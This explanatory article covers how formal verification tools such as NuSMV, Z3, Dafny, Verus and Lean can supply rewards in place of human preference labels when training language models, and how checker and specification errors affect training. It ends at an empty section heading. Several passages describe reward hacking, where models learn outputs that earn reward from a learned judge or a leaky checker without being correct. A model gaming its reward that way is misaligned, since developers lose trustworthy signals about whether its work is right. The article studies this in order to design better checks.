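# Formal verification of model outputs as a replacement for human feedback in training

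## Human feedback, automated feedback and formal checks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, found or checked by a computer, to establish that a program, plan or argument meets an exactly stated requirement. Engineers developed it for software and hardware, and since about 2023 researchers have also used it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it in a second phase, post-training, using judgements about which of its responses are good. At first, people made these judgements. Programs can now make them for some tasks, and formal checks are the most demanding of these programs.

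### How human labels enter training

Many things people want from a machine are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a numerical score, the reward, and no one knows how to compute a sensible reward for egg-scrambling from the robot's sensors. A person could watch and give the scores, but training can take thousands of hours of experience. So they had contractors compare a small number of pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip in each pair. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices and score everything else. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was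 enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

The reward model r gives each response a number. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then taken to be

exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)),

which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives A about an 88% chance. Fitting r means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible.

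*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, with about 40 contractors. The model first learned to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from every pair in each ranking, up to 36 pairs per prompt. Finally, the reward model scored the language model's answers to a third set of prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model. Labellers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

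No person reads the responses in that last stage. The language model is trained to score well on an approximation of the labellers' judgements, and it can learn to produce responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking.

Human labels also cost more than automated ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30, compared with one or two cents for an example that language models both write and judge. The human figure is rough, because it includes only wages and is calculated by dividing what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers by the number of examples they produced.

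Labellers also disagree. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons, so some disagreement comes from haste or ambiguity that discussion can resolve.

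Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on mental health with the same instructions and scoring guide. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings scored between 0.087 and 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They differed most over suicide and self-harm, and interviews showed that the differences came from clinical philosophies that each psychiatrist could explain and defend. Three raters are too few to show how common this is among experts, but the result does show that training and a shared rubric do not guarantee a shared standard. Averaging such ratings may produce a label that matches no rater's view. Annotators also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent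 ones reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Four replacements for the human label

The cheapest general substitute for human feedback is feedback from another model. A language model chooses between two responses, and training goes on as before. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that this can match human feedback on summarising and dialogue, but that the judge's biases and overconfidence carry over into the result. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources at equal cost. A few hundred dollars of model-made data produced most of the available improvement. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, and never did on summarising. A language model also judged the results, which could have favoured the model-made data, but on a sample of 50 comparisons per task it agreed with two human annotators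 about as often as they agreed with each other.

A common refinement is to give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria to check one at a time. This extends automated grading to subjects such as medicine and law, where answers have no single correct form. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that one inexpensive judge cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8% relative to their reference judges, and that models trained with it scored within about one point, on average, of those trained with the best judge they tried. The reference judges were also language models, so the savings came from replacing one model's opinion with another's.

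A program can score a response to a question with a known answer by extracting the final answer, standardising its notation and testing for a match. Someone has to supply the known answer, but the scoring itself needs no judgement. The comparison can still reject correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct mathematical answers that a rule-based program rejected, including one that wrote f(x)=2x where the answer key had spaces around the equals sign. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found that rule-based maths checkers marked correct responses wrong.

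A third substitute for human feedback is to run the code that a model writes. The developer prepares test inputs with their expected outputs and rewards the model when its program produces those outputs. Very different programs can pass the same tests, so a program doesn't have to match a reference solution.

The fourth is a formal check, in which a program determines whether the response satisfies a requirement written in a formal language, a notation with exact syntax and meaning. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) applied formal checks to driving instructions in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*. They turned each response into a state machine, counted how many traffic rules it provably obeyed, and preferred the response with the higher count, so no one had to rank the responses by hand.

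### What a proof adds to a test

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its method with a small programming task that shows how a formal check differs from a set of tests. A function receives an array a of n numbers, with positions counted from 0, and a number x. It must return the first position at which x occurs, or n if x does not occur.

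A tester might try the array [3, 5, 8]. Searching for 5 should return 1, and searching for 9 should return 3. Suppose a model writes a function that searches from the right-hand end and returns the first match. It passes both tests, along with every other test in which no number appears twice. When it searches [4, 7, 7] for 7, it returns 2 instead of 1. The tester can add that case, but no finite test suite can cover the infinitely many possible arrays.

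For a formal check, someone writes down what must be true of the returned position i, whatever the array:

- 0 ≤ i ≤ n;
- if i < n, then a[i] = x;
- for every k with 0 ≤ k < i, a[k] ≠ x.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can check a function against these conditions without running it. Suppose the function searches from the left, and its author adds a note to the loop, called an invariant, that no element before position i equals x. The verifier must then prove several logical conditions, called proof obligations. The invariant holds at the start because nothing comes before position 0. Each pass through the loop preserves it because the function moves on only after finding that a[i] differs from x. When the function stops, either at a match or at the end of the array, the three conditions follow. The proof doesn't depend on the contents of a particular array, so it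 holds for all arrays. No such proof exists for the right-to-left function, because [4, 7, 7] breaks the third condition.

### Specifications, checkers and their errors

The three conditions are a *specification*, a formal statement of what an output must satisfy. A *checker* is any program that tries to decide whether an output meets a specification, and its *verdict* is accepted, rejected or undecided. Undecided verdicts are common because proof search can run out of time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training signals, warns that a timeout does not refute anything.

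A checker is *sound* if every output it accepts meets the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every output that meets the specification. The Dafny verifier is incomplete. If the invariant is removed from the left-to-right function, the verifier may fail to prove the code correct, even though it still is. Designers of formal tools generally give up completeness before soundness. A training run that treats every failed proof as a wrong answer will therefore penalize some correct outputs.

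Soundness and completeness compare the verdict with the specification, but people also care whether the output is good. A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it passes an output that people would call wrong, and a *false rejection* when it fails one that they would call right. Even a sound checker can make false acceptances. If the example lacked its third condition, a function that returns n immediately, without looking at the array, would satisfy the specification, and the verifier would be correct to accept it. A specification can also cause false rejections. For a user who only wants to know some position of x, the third condition is too strict, and the verifier rejects the right-to-left function even though it does what the user wants.

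When a formal check replaces a human label, a proof can settle whether the output meets the specification, but not whether the specification describes what people want. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker can accept a proof of a formal statement that mistranslates the theorem its author had in mind. A person who compares two responses answers both questions with a single, vague judgment.

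The pattern of errors matters more for training than their size. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) starts with the simplest case, where errors are random. Let p be the share of wrong responses that earn the reward and q the share of right responses that miss it. A right response then earns 1 − q on average and a wrong one earns p, so the difference that training can learn from is 1 − p − q. With p at 10% and q at 20%, this difference is 70% of what it would be without errors, and right responses still earn more on average.

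Real checkers make systematic errors. If a test suite omits repeated numbers, it can accept the same faulty code on each of the many attempts a model makes during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that a checker's average error rate poorly predicts the damage to training. It compares a rule that rewarded numerical answers within an interval around the true value with a stricter rule that kept only the half of the interval on one side of that value. The stricter rule initially accepted fewer wrong answers but trained worse models, apparently because it steadily pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

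Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, gave mathematical conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also proved that what developers can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect the wrong outputs a verifier accepts. Detecting them requires separate information about correctness, such as an audit. False rejections tend to do less harm. In the evidence that Yang and colleagues survey, systematic false rejections mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can exploit may stall or ruin it. Developers therefore have good reason to want a sound checker and to read the specification closely.

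### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

Human comparisons dominated post-training for several years after 2017, with model-made labels joining them from 2022. The driving experiment of 2023 replaced the labeller with a formal check, but mainstream practice adopted simpler checks. In November 2024 *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that uses a program in place of the reward model. Others had already done this for mathematics alone, and *Tulu 3* added instructions that a program can confirm were followed. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar approach in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), using rules and test cases wherever they applied and a learned reward model for creative writing and other open tasks.

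*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) made the approach famous. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct final answers, passed tests and proper formatting. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in long training runs. However, R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek used reward models to teach helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps because longer use again led to reward hacking. It trained the helpfulness reward model on preference pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3.

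By 2026, according to Plesner and colleagues, verifiable rewards had become the standard way to train reasoning. Rubrics were extending the same style of training to subjects without an answer key. Developers often combine the two. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using checkable problems and rubric-scored questions together gave better results than using either alone. These methods still require human labour, since every new task needs an answer, a test suite, a rubric or a specification.

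Formal checks are an established source of training feedback in theorem proving, where several systems learn from whether their proofs pass in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their use for ordinary software is newer. Ma and colleagues note that most projects that pair a language model with a program verifier still use the verifier only after training, to filter or repair what the model writes.

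## What formal checkers can decide and what they report

Formal checkers fall into four main families: model checkers, solvers, program verifiers and proof assistants. The form of a model's output largely determines which a developer can use. For instance, a developer can turn a driving plan into a small state machine, while a theorem needs a proof. When a check fails, some families can produce a concrete case in which the output goes wrong, while others can only report that they have no proof.

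### Model checkers

A model checker takes a description of a finite-state system and a rule that the system should obey. The description lists the system's variables, their starting values and how they can change at each step. The checker then determines whether every possible run of the system obeys the rule.

Users usually write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of steps. It has four basic operators:

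- *always* p, written G p: p holds now and at every later step;
- *eventually* p, written F p: p holds now or at some later step;
- *next* p, written X p: p holds at the next step;
- p *until* q, written p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

*NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial*, by Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, introduces the model checker NuSMV with a counter y that starts at 0, rises by 1 at each step to 7, and then returns to 0. The rule G (y = 4 → X y = 6) requires a 6 to follow every 4. NuSMV finds the rule false and prints a counterexample trace, a run of the system that breaks it: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

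A finite run can't show that something never happens, so a counterexample to a rule containing "eventually" often has to loop. In the tutorial's example, two processes share a resource that only one of them may use at a time. NuSMV confirms that they never use it together, but it rejects the rule that a process waiting for the resource eventually gets it. It reports a trace from which a developer can see how the design fails. The first process starts waiting, and the second takes the resource. The second then releases the resource and takes it again, over and over forever, and the first gets a turn to run only while the resource is busy.

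The number of states grows exponentially with the number of processes. Each process in the example has four states and the flag that guards the resource has two, so two processes give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. Twenty processes would give more than two trillion. Model checkers can represent large groups of states compactly, but they still run out of memory on some systems. York University's *Model Checking* course slides list "unknown" as a possible answer for this reason.

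Bounded model checking takes less computation and looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length. If the user sets the limit to four steps, NuSMV finds no violation of the false rule about the counter, because the violation appears at the fifth step. Cavada and colleagues stress that such a result leaves the rule undecided.

Model checkers suit outputs that translate easily into state machines, such as controllers, communication protocols and step-by-step instructions. In the driving experiment, Yang and colleagues used NuSMV to check instructions against 15 traffic rules written in temporal logic. They also proved that a passed check carries over to the real system if the state machine includes every change the real system can make. If the model of a junction leaves out cyclists, for example, a passed check does not show what the car will do when a cyclist appears.

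### SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and searches for values that make the whole formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays or fixed-length computer words. Z3 is a widely used SMT solver. *Basic Commands*, a page from a Z3 tutorial, lists its three possible answers: "sat" if suitable values exist, "unsat" if none do, and "unknown" if Z3 cannot determine which. After "sat", the user can ask to see the values.

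To prove a claim, the user has the solver search for a case in which the claim is false. For example, to prove that x + y > 5 for all whole numbers x > 2 and y > 3, the user gives the solver the conditions x > 2, y > 3 and x + y ≤ 5. Since x is at least 3 and y is at least 4, their sum is at least 7, so no case fits. The solver returns "unsat", which proves the claim for every such pair of numbers. If the claim had been x + y > 7, the solver would have returned "sat" and could have supplied x = 3, y = 4 as a counterexample.

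A solver cannot try every value, because there are infinitely many. According to its documentation, Z3 by default builds a partial case step by step while deriving consequences that may show that no case exists. When its choices conflict, it records the reason as a new condition, which can exclude a vast number of other cases at once.

Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, turned this kind of search into a reward. Their task concerns the inputs that make a program run slowest. For one version of the sorting algorithm QuickSort with three inputs a, b and c, an analysis tool describes the worst case as

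a ≤ c, b ≤ c and a ≤ b.

The tool becomes impractical for larger inputs because the number of paths through the program can double with each added element. The language model therefore receives the conditions for several small input sizes and must write the condition for a larger one.

A text comparison with the reference would reject the answer "a ≤ b and b ≤ c", although it describes the same inputs as the longer condition above. Koh and colleagues instead have Z3 search for a case that satisfies the reference but not the answer, and for one that satisfies the answer but not the reference. If both searches return "unsat", the two conditions are equivalent. The answer "a ≤ b" alone would fail, because a = 1, b = 3, c = 2 satisfies it but not the reference.

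The reward is 0.9 for a proof of equivalence plus 0.1 for following the required answer template. A nearly correct answer gets at most the 0.1. Koh and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, with 16 attempts at each problem. On 671 test problems from 20 Java programs, it averaged 41.1%, against 9.8% for the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size and family. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 35.8%, and its reasoning model o4-mini scored 88.4%. The other models had no training on this task, so the comparison shows that training with the Z3-based reward can improve performance, but not that it works better than training with another reward.

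The team also limited the test problems to input sizes of at most 30 so that Z3 could classify every answer as right or wrong. A developer who can choose the training problems can often avoid "unknown" verdicts this way, but this leaves out the hardest problems.

### Program verifiers

Program verifiers such as Dafny try to prove that code meets its specification on every permitted input. Verus does the same for Rust programs, and Nagini for Python programs. All three translate the code and specification into proof obligations and pass these to an SMT solver.

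Koenig and Leino, in *Getting Started with Dafny*, teach the method with a function that should return the absolute value of a whole number x. The code returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. A first attempt at a specification might require only that the result y is never negative. This is a *postcondition*, a condition that must hold when the function finishes. The code satisfies it, but so does a function that always returns 0. The Dafny guide therefore arrives at three postconditions:

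- 0 ≤ y;
- if 0 ≤ x, then y = x;
- if x < 0, then y = −x.

Dafny must prove all three postconditions on both paths through the code. When x is negative, the code returns −x. To prove the first postcondition on this path, the solver searches for a number with x < 0 and −x < 0 and finds none. The second postcondition applies only when x is not negative, so it holds automatically here. The third becomes −x = −x. The other path, which returns x, is just as simple. If the programmer had forgotten the minus sign, the solver would find a violation at x = −1, where the code would return −1.

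A *precondition* is a condition that must hold before a function runs. The verifier may assume it when checking the function's body, but must prove it wherever other code calls the function. Division, for example, needs a precondition that the divisor is not zero. But a precondition can also let incorrect code pass. In one of the guide's exercises, the body of the absolute-value function is replaced with y = x + 2, and the reader has to find a precondition that lets it pass. The answer is x = −1, the only input for which x + 2 is the absolute value. With y = x + 1 there is no such integer, so the proof succeeds only with a precondition that no input satisfies. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* describes a related case in which Dafny proves a plainly false statement from a contradictory specification and, by default, gives no warning.

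When Dafny checks code that calls another function of this kind, it uses only that function's specification and ignores its body. This keeps large programs manageable, but it means that Dafny can reject correct code because a function it calls has a weak specification. If the specification of an absolute-value function requires only that the result is not negative, Dafny cannot prove that calling the function on 3 returns 3, even though it does.

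Loops need an invariant, as in the earlier array search, because the verifier cannot check every possible number of passes. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n and must return n(n + 1)/2. The invariant is that after i passes, the running total is i(i + 1)/2, which equals the required result when i reaches n. A language model that writes verified code must therefore find such invariants as well as write the program.

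When verification fails, the tool usually reports which obligations remain unproved and where they arise in the code. Ma and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

- postconditions;
- preconditions at each call;
- safety conditions, such as staying within the bounds of an array;
- loop invariants;
- termination, which requires some quantity to shrink with each pass or call until it can shrink no further.

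A developer can use a program verifier's list of unproved conditions to build a reward that gives partial credit to an incomplete proof. Program verifiers suit functions whose correct result is easier to describe than to compute. They do not check properties that the specification omits, such as speed or readability.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software that checks every inference in a proof. The user states the theorem in a formal language and builds the proof step by step. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best-known examples.

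Tan illustrates this in Lean with a theorem about two numbers a and b. The assumption h is that a = b, and the goal is to prove b = a. The user enters a command, called a tactic, that reverses the equality in h. Lean converts the tactic into a complete formal proof, and the kernel, the core of Lean that users must trust, checks that it proves b = a. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message and can show which goals remain.

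Proof assistants can handle statements that automatic solvers cannot, including most of modern mathematics. They can also verify software. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) expresses the correctness of a program C as the theorem that, for every input x, if the precondition P(x) holds, then the postcondition Q(x, C(x)) holds. The paper's language model must write the proof. It succeeded on 62.0% of 427 tasks, and its average proof length on the three benchmarks ranged from 130 to 167 lines. Many of those lines prove intermediate facts that an SMT solver might have proved automatically in Dafny.

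The extra work affects how often models succeed. Tan cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which general-purpose language models verified 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those figures predate the strongest current models, but they help explain why the choice of checker matters for training, since a reward for complete proofs gives the model little to learn from if almost every attempt fails.

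A failed Lean proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. To detect false statements, Li and colleagues have their model break a theorem into smaller claims, called lemmas, and a program tests each lemma on random inputs before any attempt to prove it. In one of their examples, a lemma states that a list is empty and also has a length greater than zero. The main theorem would follow from this contradiction, because any statement would, but the lemma itself can't be proved. A single failing input is enough to discard a lemma, but one that passes the test still needs a full proof checked by Lean.

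### Plan validators and format checks

Some checks, such as validating a plan, need almost no search. A plan validator takes a starting situation, a goal, a list of permitted actions and a proposed plan. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that follow it. Suppose a robot in the hall must fetch a cup from the kitchen, and it can pick up the cup only if it is in the same room. The validator goes through the plan one action at a time. It rejects a plan that begins with "pick up the cup", because the robot is still in the hall. If the plan begins with "go to the kitchen", the validator updates the robot's position and checks the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds.

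The work of checking a simple plan like this grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, and the validator can always report which step failed. Finding a plan may take a long search, but the language model does that. The verdict still depends on the action descriptions, so a plan can pass and then fail in a real kitchen because the cup is behind a locked door that nobody described.

Format checks take even less computation. A program can confirm that an answer contains the required tags, has fewer than 200 words or follows the syntax of a data file. These checks nearly always return a clear yes or no immediately. They test only the form of an answer, which is why Koh and colleagues assigned just a tenth of the reward to following the template.

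### Why correct outputs can fail

Apart from these simple checks, every family of checker can fail to reach a decision. One reason is that some problems are *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer every instance correctly in finite time. The Dafny documentation gives two examples that arise in ordinary specifications: arithmetic in which unknown whole numbers are multiplied together, and general first-order logic, which allows statements about "every" and "some" object. A systematic search would eventually find a proof of any valid first-order statement but might run forever on an invalid one, so it is impossible to tell from a long search alone whether the statement is valid.

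Other problems are decidable but can take too long to solve. Z3's teaching material lists linear arithmetic over whole numbers, where unknowns may be added but not multiplied together, as NP-complete. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, although solvers handle many practical examples in a fraction of a second. Developers therefore set a time limit, and checking a correct output may exceed it.

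Small differences in how a statement is written can also affect whether, and how easily, a checker can prove it. The Dafny documentation gives the example that setting the last binary digit of a 32-bit number to zero never makes the number larger. Dafny proves this easily when the statement treats the number as a string of binary digits throughout. If the number starts as an ordinary integer, the proof takes about seven times as much work. If the result must also be converted back to an integer, Dafny cannot prove the statement, although it is still true.

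A checker can give different verdicts on the same code. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) presents a function for adding fractions that passes in version 3.13.1 but fails in version 4. Adding an unused variable makes it fail in the older version too. The solver makes many arbitrary choices during its search, and irrelevant details such as names and the order of definitions can influence them. An improved version of the function still failed in two of five runs when the tool shuffled these details. With the proof split into three lemmas, all five runs succeeded.

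Such variation adds noise to training, because two equally correct programs can earn different rewards if the solver happens to find only one of the proofs. Developers can remove some of this noise by limiting the number of operations the solver performs instead of its running time. The same version of Z3 on the same type of machine repeats this count exactly, whereas running time depends on what else the machine is doing. The reward is still biased towards correct programs that are easy to verify. This bias may not be entirely harmful, since Dafny notes that code with small, separate proof steps also tends to be easier for people to read.

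*Integrated Environment for Diagnosing Verification Errors*, by Christakis, Leino and colleagues, distinguishes genuine errors, spurious warnings and timeouts among failed verification attempts. Telling them apart can take considerable work. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, part of the manual for a verifier for the SPARK programming language, recommends allowing more time or trying another prover, but notes that more time can help only if the first attempt reached its time limit.

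A checker can display an apparent counterexample that could never occur in a real run. The NuSMV tutorial includes a counter that runs from 0 to 7, so it never exceeds 12. One of NuSMV's methods is meant to prove this by showing that no single step can take the counter from an allowed value to a forbidden one. The proof fails, and NuSMV displays a step from 12 to 13, even though the counter never reaches 12. A more thorough method of induction can prove some rules that this one cannot.

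Training setups often ignore these distinctions. Ma and colleagues, for example, report a timeout to the model as a failure to verify. This is reasonable if timeouts are rare or mostly affect bad programs. Where a checker can supply a genuine counterexample, a developer could treat it as firm evidence of an error and give undecided outputs a neutral score or leave them out of training.

The table compares the checks by the kind of task they suit.

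| Task | What the checker tests | What it returns | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers, protocols and instructions as state machines | Whether every run obeys the temporal rules | True, false with a trace, or undecided | Whether the state machine matches the real system |
| Logical and numerical conditions | Whether any case separates the answer from the reference | Equivalent, a case where they differ, or unknown | Whether the reference is right |
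| Programs with specifications | Whether the code meets its specification on all permitted inputs | Verified, a list of unproved obligations, or a timeout | Excluded inputs and any requirement missing from the specification |
| Mathematical theorems and difficult program proofs | Whether each inference in the proof is valid | Accepted, or an error and the remaining goals | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
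| Plans made of defined actions | Whether each action is possible and the plan reaches the goal | Valid, or the step or goal that fails | Whether the action descriptions are accurate |
| Answers in a fixed format | Whether the text follows the pattern | Yes or no | Whether the content is correct |

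## Writing the specification and translating the output

A formal checker needs both a specification and an output in a form it can read. But people usually describe what they want in ordinary language, and language models often answer in it. Someone must therefore translate the request into a specification and, unless the model already writes code or formal proofs, translate the output too. A mistake in either translation can produce the wrong reward even if the checker works perfectly.

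### Sources of specifications

Experts can write specifications by hand, but this is slow. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying the program Amazon Web Services uses to authorize requests took four expert person-years. Such work includes stating what the code should do and writing invariants and other notes that help the verifier find a proof. In one of the paper's examples, a C function that adds an item to the end of a list has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of notes.

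Rule books and engineering documents already list what a system must do, but in prose. Fang, Jin and colleagues, in *RESTL*, train a model to translate such requirements into signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic with measured quantities and time limits. One requirement for a car's transmission is that, during the next 21 time units, whenever the velocity exceeds 40, the engine speed must drop below 2500 within four time units. The formula is

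G[0,21] (velocity > 40 → F[1,4] (RPM < 2500)),

where the brackets give the period to which each operator applies. Even this short translation involves a choice. The English doesn't say whether a drop that happens at once and lasts only a moment is enough, but the formula starts counting one time unit later, so such a drop would not satisfy it.

Small translation errors can change what a rule requires. Fang and colleagues show a language model translating "remains less than 0.3" with "eventually" instead of "always", so a signal that dipped below 0.3 once would satisfy the formula. In another case, the model left out the condition that the car is in reverse gear, so the rule required the rear brake to activate whenever the rear radar detected an obstacle, even if the car was driving forwards.

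Existing verified programs and proofs come with specifications written by people. Fan and colleagues took 50 verified programs from the public collection of 770 C programs for VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manage memory directly. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) collected about 18,800 theorems with their proofs from two Lean libraries for *AIPROVER*. A developer can remove the code or the proof, keep the specification and train a model to write the missing part. This works only for subjects that people have already formalized. If the training task also needs a description in English, a model can write one from the formal statement. Jana and colleagues did this for their theorems because language models translate from formal to natural language much more accurately than the reverse.

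For new tasks, the easiest way to get a specification is autoformalization, in which a model writes it from a natural-language description. In 2026, several projects measured how often the resulting specification matches the meaning of the description.

### How faithful model-written specifications are

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. Each specification had a precondition and a postcondition, and either could be too strict or too loose.

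A search through a sorted array illustrates the possible mistakes. The program must return the first position of a number k, or −1 if k is absent. For the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the correct answer is 1, counting positions from 0. The table also shows how each mistake would affect a reward based on the specification.

| Mistake | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each number must be larger than the one before | Code that mishandles repeated numbers can pass |
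| Precondition too loose | The array may be unsorted | Correct code that relies on the sorting fails |
| Postcondition too strict | The answer −1 is never allowed | Correct code fails when k is absent |
| Postcondition too loose | Any position of k will do | Code that returns 3 can pass |

A strict precondition can thus be as dangerous as a loose postcondition, because it leaves fewer inputs for the code to handle.

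To find such mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues ran each specification on cases with known answers. The official Codeforces tests supplied valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs came from "hacks", inputs that competitors write to break one another's programs. Each problem had 234 cases on average, and a specification passed only if it classified all of them correctly. Verus specifications are logical statements that don't normally run, so the team extended a Verus tool that turns them into executable Rust code.

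Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a passing specification for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Developers have since released stronger models, but the mistakes are still informative. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the test had included only cases that a specification should accept, which means that many of its specifications also accepted cases they should have rejected.

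A model that could solve a problem did not always write a good specification for it. The team had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary Python programs for 187 of the problems for which it had written a faulty specification, and it solved 153 of them. It was also unreliable at judging its own specifications, marking as correct 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests. A developer who used such a judge to select specifications for training would keep about a quarter of the faulty ones. The tests can also miss mistakes in a specification.

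*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) asks for specifications written as Python functions that check a program's inputs and outputs while it runs. One task is to find the positions of two different elements of a list that add up to a target. For the list [3, 2, 4] and the target 6, the answer is positions 1 and 2, counting from 0. The postcondition must require that the two positions differ and that their elements add up to the target. Without the first requirement, a program could return position 0 twice, since 3 + 3 = 6.

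The harder part of the benchmark uses 500 real issues from open-source projects. A specification must accept the repaired software's behaviour and reject the buggy version's. The best of 15 models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded on only 20.2%. Most errors came from failures to resolve dependencies within these large projects, so the score reflects the difficulty of both writing working code for an unfamiliar project and understanding what the software should do.

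Fan and colleagues tested a later stage, in which models received 303 C functions with a description of the intended behaviour and had to add whatever VeriFast needed to verify them. The models preserved the intended preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of verifier, such as its syntax and its rules for reasoning about memory. Some inputs already stated the behaviour in VeriFast's own language, so the 92% does not measure translation alone. Even so, a training reward based on VeriFast's verdict would have given nothing to many functions whose specifications preserved the intended behaviour.

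### Matching a formal statement to the theorem

In mathematics, the specification is the statement of the theorem. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, lists four questions to ask of any Lean proof, and the first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. It gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Lean version is:

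for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement that no natural numbers x, y and z satisfy x³ + y³ = z³ is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but no one can prove it. If a developer used it for training, every honest attempt would fail and the model would learn nothing. A mistake that makes a theorem easier can do more damage, because the model can prove the wrong statement and be rewarded for it.

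A formal statement can also be correct but describe a different result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these 290 the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but anyone who takes "checked in Lean" to mean that the whole paper was checked would be mistaken in these cases.

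A Lean expert can usually compare two statements easily, but some formal statements depend on many definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

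### Turning the output into something a checker can read

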